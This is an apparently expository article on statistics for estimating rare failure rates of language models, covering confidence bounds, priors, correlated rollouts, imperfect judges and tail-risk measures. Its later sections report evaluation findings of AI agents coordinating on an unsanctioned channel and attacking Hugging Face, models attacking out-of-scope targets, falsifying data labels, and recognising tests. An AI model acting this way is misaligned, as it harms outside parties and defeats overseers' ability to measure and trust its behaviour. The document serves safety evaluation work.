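# Estimating rare-failure rates from finite samples and the bias it introduces into optimization

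## What is being estimated and why small samples miss it

Rare-event estimation is the part of statistics concerned with finding the probability of rare events from simulations or tests that may not contain a single instance. Engineers use it to estimate how often a building will fail in an earthquake or an aircraft in turbulence. Beck and Zuev (2015) give these examples in *Rare Event Simulation* and call an event rare when its probability is around one in a thousand or lower. In recent years researchers have applied the same methods to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually choose each token partly by chance. The event might be a model writing working instructions for making a toxic gas, or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) deleting a company's database. Developers would like to know before release how often such an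 event will happen.

A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about once a day if people use it a million times a day. If the developer tests it 10,000 times before release, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.99, so about 99 in 100 such tests would miss the problem.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do the first half of this calculation in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, but they conflate the expected number of failures in the day with the chance of at least one. The expected number is one, while the chance of at least one is only about 63%, because some days bring two or three failures and others none.

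A service with a million uses a day is small by current standards. ChatGPT alone received 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and a year later OpenAI said it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). At 2.5 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens 2,500 times a day and a one-in-a-billion failure two or three times. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They point out that such a set can miss failures even when its prompts come from the same distribution as real users' prompts, simply because it is so much smaller.

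### Failure rate, VaR and CVaR

A *rollout* is one complete output, or one complete sequence of actions, sampled from the model. A *judge* (a program, another model or a person) decides whether the rollout counts as a failure, or gives it a loss, which is a number that is higher for worse outcomes. The *failure rate* $p$ is the probability that one use of the model, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, ends in the specified failure.

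The failure rate $p$ depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The judge that Angell and colleagues use scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for harm, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would have left $p$ the same or raised it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares several models under narrower and broader definitions of failure, and even the ratios between the models' rates change with the definition.

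The failure rate fixes how bad an outcome has to be and asks how often it happens. *Value at risk* (VaR), a measure from finance, turns the question round. It fixes a fraction $\alpha$ of worst outcomes and asks where that fraction begins: VaR is the loss that the outcome exceeds with probability $\alpha$. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$. For a loss $L$ with a continuous distribution, the definitions in Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, come to

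$$P(L > \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha) = \alpha, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = E[\,L \mid L \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\,],$$

and it follows that CVaR is never smaller than VaR.

Suppose a judge gives ten rollouts the losses 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 60, and assume for now that this list is everything the model can do. A loss of 50 or more counts as a failure, and $\alpha$ is 20%, so the worst fraction is the two largest losses. The first row below gives the three measures for this list, and each later row changes one loss.

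| Change to the list | Failure rate | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8 | 34 |
| The 60 becomes 100 | 10% | 8 | 54 |
| The 60 becomes 45 | 0% | 8 | 26.5 |
| The 8 becomes 40 | 10% | 40 | 50 |

The VaR column uses the sample estimator from *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001), which takes the smallest loss among the worst fraction. On a list this short, that choice is a convention, since any number from 7 up to just below 8 also has exactly two losses above it. Rockafellar and Uryasev's definition would give 7. The two estimates converge with many rollouts and a continuous loss.

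The second row shows why Acerbi and Tasche object to VaR, which stays the same even though the worst outcome gets much worse. They also object that VaR can make a combination look riskier than the sum of its parts. If two software tools fail independently, each in 0.6% of uses, with a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then each has a VaR of 0 at $\alpha$ = 1%. A task that uses both and adds up their losses goes wrong about 1.2% of the time, so its VaR is 1. The CVaR of a combination never exceeds the sum of its parts' CVaRs, which is one reason to prefer minimizing CVaR.

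CVaR adds information beyond the failure rate $p$ only when some failures are worse than others. If every loss is 0 or 1 and $p$ is below $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of rollouts contains all the failures plus some harmless rollouts, so CVaR is just $p/\alpha$. At $\alpha$ = 1%, a failure rate of one in a million gives a CVaR of one in ten thousand and a VaR of zero.

### Random prompts and random outputs

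A model receives different prompts from one use to the next, and it may sample different outputs for the same prompt. The *prompt risk* $r(x)$ is the probability that the model fails on a fixed prompt $x$, taken over the randomness of its output. (Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability.) The failure rate is the average prompt risk over the prompts the model receives, $p = E[r(x)]$.

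Very different models can have the same average failure rate $p$. One model might fail with probability $10^{-6}$ on every prompt. Another might fail every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Both have $p = 10^{-6}$, and users as a group would see failures equally often. But sampling a million outputs from a single ordinary prompt would yield one failure on average from the first model and almost surely none from the second.

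Papers differ in whether they estimate over random prompts, random outputs or both, so their probabilities are not directly comparable. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has the model always emit its most probable token. The output is then a fixed function of the prompt, and all the randomness lies in the prompts. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold one prompt fixed and let the output vary, as do Angell and colleagues. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, work with one prompt or a few. Jones and colleagues need both kinds of randomness, because they measure the risk of each test prompt and then forecast the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

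An experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much the randomness of the output matters in practice. They put 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five small open models, without using tricks to get round the models' safety training. They first took a single answer to each request, built from the most probable tokens, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

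| Model | Single answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the rise could come from the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of safe requests. But if its false-alarm rate were that high for every model, Olmo-3-7B would have scored above 17.9%, so much of the increase for the Llama models is probably real. The ranking also changed with the number of samples. With few samples per request, the 8B Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after about 1,000 it gave them to more.

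### Counting failures

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is to draw $n$ rollouts from the model itself, count the failures $K$, and report $\hat p = K/n$. This is *naive sampling*, also called direct or crude Monte Carlo. An estimator's *bias* is its average over many repetitions of the test minus the true value, and its *variance* measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average. An estimator is *consistent* if it converges to the true value as $n$ grows without limit.

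Naive sampling is unbiased at any $n$ and consistent, but these properties help little with 10,000 rollouts and $p = 10^{-6}$. About 99 in 100 such tests give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the others contain one failure and give an estimate of one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. The estimates average to exactly $p$ because rare, very large overestimates offset the usual underestimates, but no single test can give an estimate close to $p$.

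Beck and Zuev also give a Bayesian treatment of $p$, with a uniform prior on $[0, 1]$. The posterior mean is $(K+1)/(n+2)$. This estimator is also consistent, and its bias vanishes as $n$ grows, but at $n$ = 10,000 and $p = 10^{-6}$ it averages about $10^{-4}$, a bias of roughly $100p$.

The variance of the naive estimate takes two steps to derive. Score each rollout 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The score has mean $p$, and since squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, its square also has mean $p$. Its variance is therefore $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and dividing it by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

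$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

Dividing by $p$ matters because a standard error can be small in absolute terms and still be much larger than $p$. With 10,000 rollouts and $p = 10^{-6}$, the standard error is one in 100,000, which is ten times $p$. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues on these grounds that an estimate of a tiny probability is meaningful only if its error is small relative to that probability. Naive sampling will most likely give an estimate of zero unless $n$ is huge, and by this standard zero is a large error.

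Precision depends on $np$, the expected number of failures in the test. A relative error of 10% requires 100 expected failures, which takes $10^8$ rollouts at $p = 10^{-6}$.

| Failure rate $p$ | Failures a day at a million uses | Chance that 10,000 rollouts show none | Rollouts for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 0.005% | $10^5$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | 100 | 37% | $10^6$ |
| $10^{-5}$ | 10 | 90% | $10^7$ |
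| $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 99% | $10^8$ |

Kim, Gu and colleagues also calculate ten million model calls for the $10^{-5}$ case, a model that is right 99.999% of the time. At a cent per rollout, which would be cheap for an agent that works for an hour, the last row costs a million dollars for one model and one kind of failure. Halving the error would quadruple the cost. A developer who needs only an upper confidence bound on $p$ can use fewer rollouts. Importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution where failures are common and then corrects for the difference, can sometimes greatly reduce the number needed.

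One strength of naive sampling is that its accuracy depends only on $p$ and $n$, as Beck and Zuev stress. A failure scattered over a thousand unrelated kinds of output is no harder to count than one that always takes the same form. For this reason, researchers still use very large naive samples to check more sophisticated methods when feasible.

The formula assumes independent rollouts, each with a fresh prompt. Tests often reuse prompts to save effort. With $m$ prompts and $k$ outputs from each, the variance of the estimated failure rate becomes

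$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r(x))}{m} + \frac{E[\,r(x)(1-r(x))\,]}{mk}.$$

Sampling more outputs per prompt shrinks only the second term. The first term reflects how unevenly risk is spread over prompts, and only more prompts can reduce it. The stress-testing paper sampled 9,000 outputs per model, but from 90 prompts. The effective sample size is 9,000 if a model has the same small risk on every prompt, but 90 if it always fails on a few prompts and never on the others. The paper predicts incidents in deployment by multiplying the estimated rate by the expected number of queries, so the prediction has the same relative error as the estimated rate.

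*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimating a failure rate can hide a real failure mode, while overestimating it raises false alarms or sends auditors to the wrong place. Both errors matter more when the estimate guides training or model selection, because the process will favour whatever makes the estimate low, including mistakes in the estimate itself. ARC's proposal to train a model until its estimated failure probability falls is one example.

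## What a count of few or no failures shows

A test with no failures gives a naive estimate of zero, which is almost never the true rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a base model and a fine-tuned version of it that each typically produce no failures in 2,000 rollouts, which makes it impossible to tell from those rollouts whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. Still, seeing no failures limits how high the rate can plausibly be.

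### No failures

If rollouts are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ of them contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the smaller this chance. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which it has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 10,000 clean rollouts, the bound is $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$. Taking logarithms shows that the bound is close to $3/n$, since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing the bound in 1983. A clean result on AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, gives a bound of about 0.6%.

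A different confidence level changes only the 0.05 in the formula. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula for a simulated walking robot and finds that about 45 episodes without a failure show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above $p_U$ would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below $p_U$, because that probability also depends on what one believed about the rate before the test.

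Lowering the bound to $10^{-6}$ takes three million rollouts without a failure, far fewer than the hundred million needed to estimate that rate to within 10%. But a model that fails once in a million uses has only a 5% chance of completing three million rollouts without a failure, while one that fails once in ten million has a 74% chance. So a model has to be much safer than the bound before its developer can expect to demonstrate the bound.

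The developer also has to fix $n$ in advance. *CORE-RL* suggests saving effort by adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible, but this can weaken the guarantee if the developer computes the bound at each stage. Suppose a robot passes if it has no failures in 45 episodes. If it has exactly one, it gets 32 more episodes and passes if it has no failures in those. Either result would meet the 90% standard in a test of fixed length, but with two chances to pass, a robot with a failure rate of exactly 5% passes 14.5% of the time instead of 10%. Testing many models and reporting only those with the fewest failures weakens the guarantee in a similar way.

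### A few failures

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* extends the same reasoning to any count $k$. Its lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would:

$$P(K \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(K \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

The solutions are quantiles of beta distributions. If $B^{-1}(q; a, b)$ is the $q$-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, then

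$$p_L = B^{-1}(0.025;\, k,\, n-k+1), \qquad p_U = B^{-1}(0.975;\, k+1,\, n-k).$$

*RubricWorld* (2026) uses the one-sided versions to decide whether to accept changes to an automated grader. It notes that the beta distribution is only a way to compute the bound and doesn't represent a prior belief. For 10 failures in 10,000 rollouts, the interval runs from $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$, a range of almost a factor of four.

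Introductory courses usually teach the normal approximation, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. The table compares the two for 10,000 rollouts.

| Failures | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 1 | $-1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ to $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 3 | $-0.4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $6.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |
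| 10 | $3.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$ |

(With no failures the Clopper-Pearson bound is about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end.)

The normal approximation computes its standard error from the observed failures, so its interval has zero width when there are none. The interval is also symmetric, while the distribution of a small count is skewed. At $p = 10^{-4}$, 37% of tests with 10,000 rollouts contain no failures and produce an interval from 0 to 0, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. At $p = 10^{-6}$, it contains the true rate 1% of the time. With 100 failures, the two methods agree to within about 2%.

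Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every $p$, but it can't produce a positive lower bound from a test with no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a major limitation, because finding a positive lower bound for a rare harm can take an enormous number of samples.

### How much depends on the prior

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the failure rate $p$ is below a given value, but it needs a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs about $p$ before the test. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, the posterior after $n$ clean rollouts is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b+n$. The next table compares five priors after 10,000 clean rollouts. The log-uniform priors spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude.

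| Prior for $p$ | Median before | Median after | 95% upper bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 ($a=b=1$) | 0.5 | $6.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Jeffreys ($a=b=\tfrac12$) | 0.5 | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Log-uniform, $10^{-9}$ to 0.1 | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Log-uniform, $10^{-12}$ to 0.1 | $3.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
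| Beta with $a=1$, $b=10^6$ | $6.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The medians after the test differ by a factor of about 9,000, even though the data are identical. Before the test, the uniform prior assigns 99.9% probability to failure rates above one in a thousand, so it isn't neutral, though it can look that way because it nearly reproduces the rule of three. The two log-uniform priors differ only in their lowest allowed rate. That choice changes the median by a factor of thirty, and the test provides no information about it.

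Kaur avoids choosing a full prior by comparing two candidate rates. A test of $n$ samples with no failures multiplies the odds of a higher rate $p_1$ against a lower rate $p_0$ by $[(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)]^n$. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, this factor is 0.77. For 10,000 rollouts and rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$, it is 0.991. The second test barely changes the odds, so confidence that the rate is $10^{-7}$ rather than $10^{-6}$ must come almost entirely from the prior.

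Kaur also argues that when failures are common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The example compares candidate rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 prompts. But these rates predict about five and three failures respectively, so one failure also favours the lower rate, and both results are reassuring. Kaur's conclusion is more useful for rare harms. If 100,000 prompts is the practical limit, a clean benchmark can't even halve the odds of a rate against half that rate once the rate is below about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$. Below that point, the argument has to rely on other kinds of evidence.

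### Many rollouts from few prompts

All of these bounds assume independent rollouts. The variance formula given earlier for $m$ random prompts with $k$ rollouts each shows the effect of repeating prompts, and it follows from the law of total variance. On a prompt with risk $r(x)$, the average of $k$ rollouts has mean $r(x)$ and variance $r(x)(1-r(x))/k$. For one random prompt, the total variance is therefore the variance of $r(x)$ plus the mean of $r(x)(1-r(x))/k$. Averaging over $m$ independent prompts divides this sum by $m$.

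Let $\rho = \operatorname{Var}(r(x))/[p(1-p)]$. This is the correlation between two rollouts on the same prompt. It is 0 if every prompt is equally risky and 1 if each prompt always fails or never does. Substituting it into the formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{mk}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr], \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent rollouts that would be equally precise. With 100 prompts, 100 rollouts each and $\rho = 0.1$, the 10,000 rollouts are worth 917. Ten times as many rollouts on the same prompts raise this only to 991, and no number can raise it above $m/\rho = 1{,}000$.

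$\rho$ can't be estimated from a test with no failures. If every prompt either always fails or never does, 10,000 rollouts without a failure from 100 prompts are equivalent to only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%.

When new prompts use none of the budget, the best plan is therefore one rollout per prompt. If a new prompt uses $c$ times as much of the budget as a rollout, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest with $k \approx \sqrt{c(1-\rho)/\rho}$ rollouts per prompt. For example, if building an agent test's environment uses as much of the budget as 25 rollouts, each environment would get 15 rollouts at $\rho = 0.1$. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. Differences between questions were the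 largest source of variance, so its method adds questions first and uses the remaining calls for rewordings only after it has used every question. The rewordings eventually halved the error compared with stopping when the questions ran out.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for a benchmark of fixed size $N_0$. When $m$ of its prompts are tested, the between-prompt term is multiplied by $1 - m/N_0$, so it vanishes once the test includes every prompt. This reduction is right for estimating the score on the benchmark itself, but the full term still applies to a developer estimating performance on users' prompts, because the benchmark is only a sample of those.

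Repeating some tasks helps evaluators measure how precise an estimate is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs per task. If all five runs of a task would agree, one run gives the exact score, but the evaluator can't tell from that run whether they would. With a budget of 1,100 runs, they run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then use the number of disagreements to bound the error. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this method gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. The intervals are for the score on the planned runs, so they don't include uncertainty about new tasks.

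Repetition also helps find the prompts on which a model can fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, with 5 outputs per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The overall rate of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. They trained a classifier on the 5-output results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. Of the prompts it ranked in the top tenth, 40.8% failed later, compared with 16.0% of all apparently safe prompts. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked nearly as well.

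Some rules for distributing a rollout budget run a short pilot, then give more rollouts to prompts whose results varied more. Like the normal approximation, these rules work poorly when failures are rare, because a prompt with no failures in the pilot has an estimated variance of zero. The rule then gives that prompt no more rollouts. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites severe allocation failures of this kind when pilot data are sparse.

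### Agents that influence one another

Fresh prompts don't guarantee independence if agents can affect one another. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 of them had shared an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

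Suppose there were 20,000 agents in all, 700 of which attacked. If we treated them as independent, we would estimate an attack rate of 3.5% with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, and expect a rerun to almost certainly produce between 600 and 800 attackers. That prediction is not credible, because the agents communicated through a software repository they happened to share, and without it the count might have been close to zero. For estimating how often such an attack occurs, the 700 attackers are closer to one observation than to 700.

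The clustering formula applies here if we treat each group of connected agents as one prompt. In the worst case, either all the agents in a group fail or none do, and a test of $B$ groups with no failures gives an upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/B}$, however many agents each group contains. With one group the bound is 95%, so the test provides almost no information about the failure rate.

Testing agents separately can also miss failures that happen only when several agents act together. METR found that agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Even when the average rate is right, dependence between failures changes how they are spread over time. An average of one failure a day could mean about one on most days, or 700 at once about every two years.

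### When the judge is wrong

Suppose that a judge flags a real failure with probability $s$, its *sensitivity*, and wrongly flags a harmless rollout with probability $f$, its *false-positive rate*. The rate of flags is then

$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

If the true failure rate is $10^{-5}$ and a judge catches every failure but has a false-positive rate of $10^{-3}$, the flag rate is $1.01 \times 10^{-3}$, about a hundred times the failure rate. A test of 10,000 rollouts then produces about ten flags, and 99 out of 100 flags are false. The Clopper-Pearson interval for ten flags starts at $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$, 48 times the true failure rate. The interval is correct for the flag rate, so more rollouts would only narrow it around that rate, not the failure rate.

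The standard correction solves the equation for $p$:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q - \hat f}{\hat s - \hat f}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing which examples to label by hand. Both papers estimate $s$ and $f$ from a hand-labelled calibration set.

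The correction works badly for rare failures because its numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. With $N$ hand-labelled harmless rollouts, the standard error of $\hat f$ is about $\sqrt{f/N}$. Making this as small as $p$ requires $N = f/p^2$, or ten million labels in the example. Anyone who labelled ten million ordinary rollouts would also find about 100 real failures, enough to estimate $p$ to within 10% without the judge.

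The estimate can also come out negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such values to zero, as most users would. Over many tests this biases the estimate upwards, because it raises the negative values and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper's false-positive rate of 3.2% comes from 3 errors in 94 cases, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of roughly 0.7% to 9%.

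A judge can also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in a deployed agent, and concludes that a flag rate near zero was uninformative. When a judge flags none of $n$ rollouts, the rule of three bounds the failure rate $p$ only if the judge's sensitivity $s$ has been measured. It then bounds $sp$ by $3/n$, so the upper bound on $p$ is $3/(sn)$. At $s = 0.2$, 10,000 rollouts without a flag give a bound of $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$.

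A correction that works for one model may not work for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $s - f$ for a judge grading biology answers and found 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. That judge flags correct answers rather than failures, but the algebra is the same. Using one model's calibration for both can make the worse model seem better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead combines a small hand-labelled set with known limits on the judge's error rates. For rare failures, those limits would have to be very tight. In the example above, if we know only that $f$ is at most $10^{-3}$, $p$ could be anywhere between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$.

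Having people check every flag usually takes less work, and it removes false alarms but not misses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much the checking matters. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, an automated monitor raised 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000, about 27 of each model's flags would be false, leaving about 7 real failures for Astra and 46 for Sol. The monitor also has a higher severity level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says only false positives and deliberately constructed tests have triggered that level.

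### When deployment differs from the test

A bound holds only for the distribution the rollouts were drawn from. If a share $\varepsilon$ of real uses is of a kind the test left out, the failure rate in deployment could be as high as $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p_U$. When $\varepsilon$ is 1%, no number of rollouts without a failure can bring the bound on the deployment failure rate below 1%.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model fails. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the second result has an upper limit of 1.4%, far below the 12% rate under the original wording.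 Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the prompts explained the harm false labels would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour, measured over only three days, were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Anthropic reports significantly more awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

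How much a model's awareness of being tested distorts a count depends on which tests it recognizes. If it recognizes half of them at random and always behaves well in those, the measured rate is half the true one, a modest error next to the uncertainty of a small count. If it recognizes exactly the tests it would otherwise fail, the measured rate is zero whatever the true rate. Tests that plant a temptation are an obvious candidate for this second case. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and placed two vulnerable services nearby that they were not allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did, but OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

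The simulated coding tasks are closer to deployment because they replay real requests from OpenAI's staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model voiced such awareness, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness could. Test awareness may also inflate the failure rate. The AI Security Institute could not tell whether Astra attacked outside targets partly because it had worked out that they were simulated. If it did, the 12% would overstate the risk in real use.

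## Why sample quantiles and tail averages err in small samples

A judge that grades severity provides more information than one that only counts failures, but VaR and CVaR depend on only the few largest losses. Among 10,000 rollouts, about 100 belong to the worst 1% of all possible rollouts, about one to the worst 0.01%, and most likely none to the worst millionth. The plug-in estimators of VaR and CVaR treat the sample as the whole distribution, so they use the worst 1% of the sample in place of the worst 1% of all possible rollouts.

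### The distribution of a sorted loss

The $n$ losses, sorted from smallest to largest, are $L_{(1)} \le \dots \le L_{(n)}$. The $j$-th smallest, $L_{(j)}$, is called the $j$-th *order statistic*, and the plug-in VaR is one of these. If $\alpha n$ is a whole number $k$, the plug-in VaR is the $k$-th largest loss under Acerbi and Tasche's convention and the $(k+1)$-th largest under Rockafellar and Uryasev's definition.

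To see how far an order statistic can stray, write each loss as $L = F^{-1}(U)$, where $F^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the losses and $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Sorting the losses also sorts the $U$'s. The $j$-th smallest $U$ lies below $u$ exactly when at least $j$ of the $n$ do, which has a binomial probability. Differentiating that probability in $u$ gives the density $f_{j,\,n+1-j}$ of a beta distribution:

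$$U_{(j)} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(j,\, n+1-j), \qquad E[U_{(j)}] = \frac{j}{n+1}, \qquad E[L_{(j)}] = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\, f_{j,\,n+1-j}(u)\, du.$$

The expected value of a sample quantile is a weighted average of the true quantiles near it. In 95% of samples, the largest of 100 losses falls between the 96.4th and 99.97th percentiles of the true distribution, while the 100th largest loss from 10,000 rollouts falls between about the 98.8th and 99.2nd.

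The error in a sample quantile depends on how steep the quantile function is. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that $P(L > x) = e^{-x}$, the true VaR at $\alpha = 1\%$ is 4.61. In a sample of 100 losses, the largest usually falls between 3.3 and 8.3 and averages 5.19, while the second largest averages 4.19. The plug-in VaR is therefore too high on average if the convention uses the largest loss, and too low if it uses the second largest.

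The better convention depends on what the estimate is for. A new loss exceeds the largest of 100 earlier ones with probability 1/101, almost exactly the intended 1%, even though the largest loss overestimates VaR on average. It exceeds the second largest about 2% of the time. Pitera and Schmidt (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of risk*, similarly call an estimate unbiased if it is large enough to serve as a reserve against the risk, which isn't the same as being right on average. By their standard, the usual practice in finance, which is to fit a distribution and plug in the fitted parameters, understates risk.

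### CVaR as a minimum

Rockafellar and Uryasev found that a single minimization gives both VaR and CVaR. In the notation of Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, which matches the one used here apart from the name of the threshold $t$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \; g(t), \qquad g(t) = t + \frac{1}{\alpha} E\big[(L - t)_+\big],$$

where $(L-t)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $t$, or zero if it doesn't. Raising $t$ slightly increases the first term at rate 1 and reduces the second at rate $P(L > t)/\alpha$. The two balance when $P(L > t) = \alpha$, so the best threshold is VaR. At that threshold, $g$ is VaR plus the average excess over VaR among the worst fraction $\alpha$, which is CVaR.

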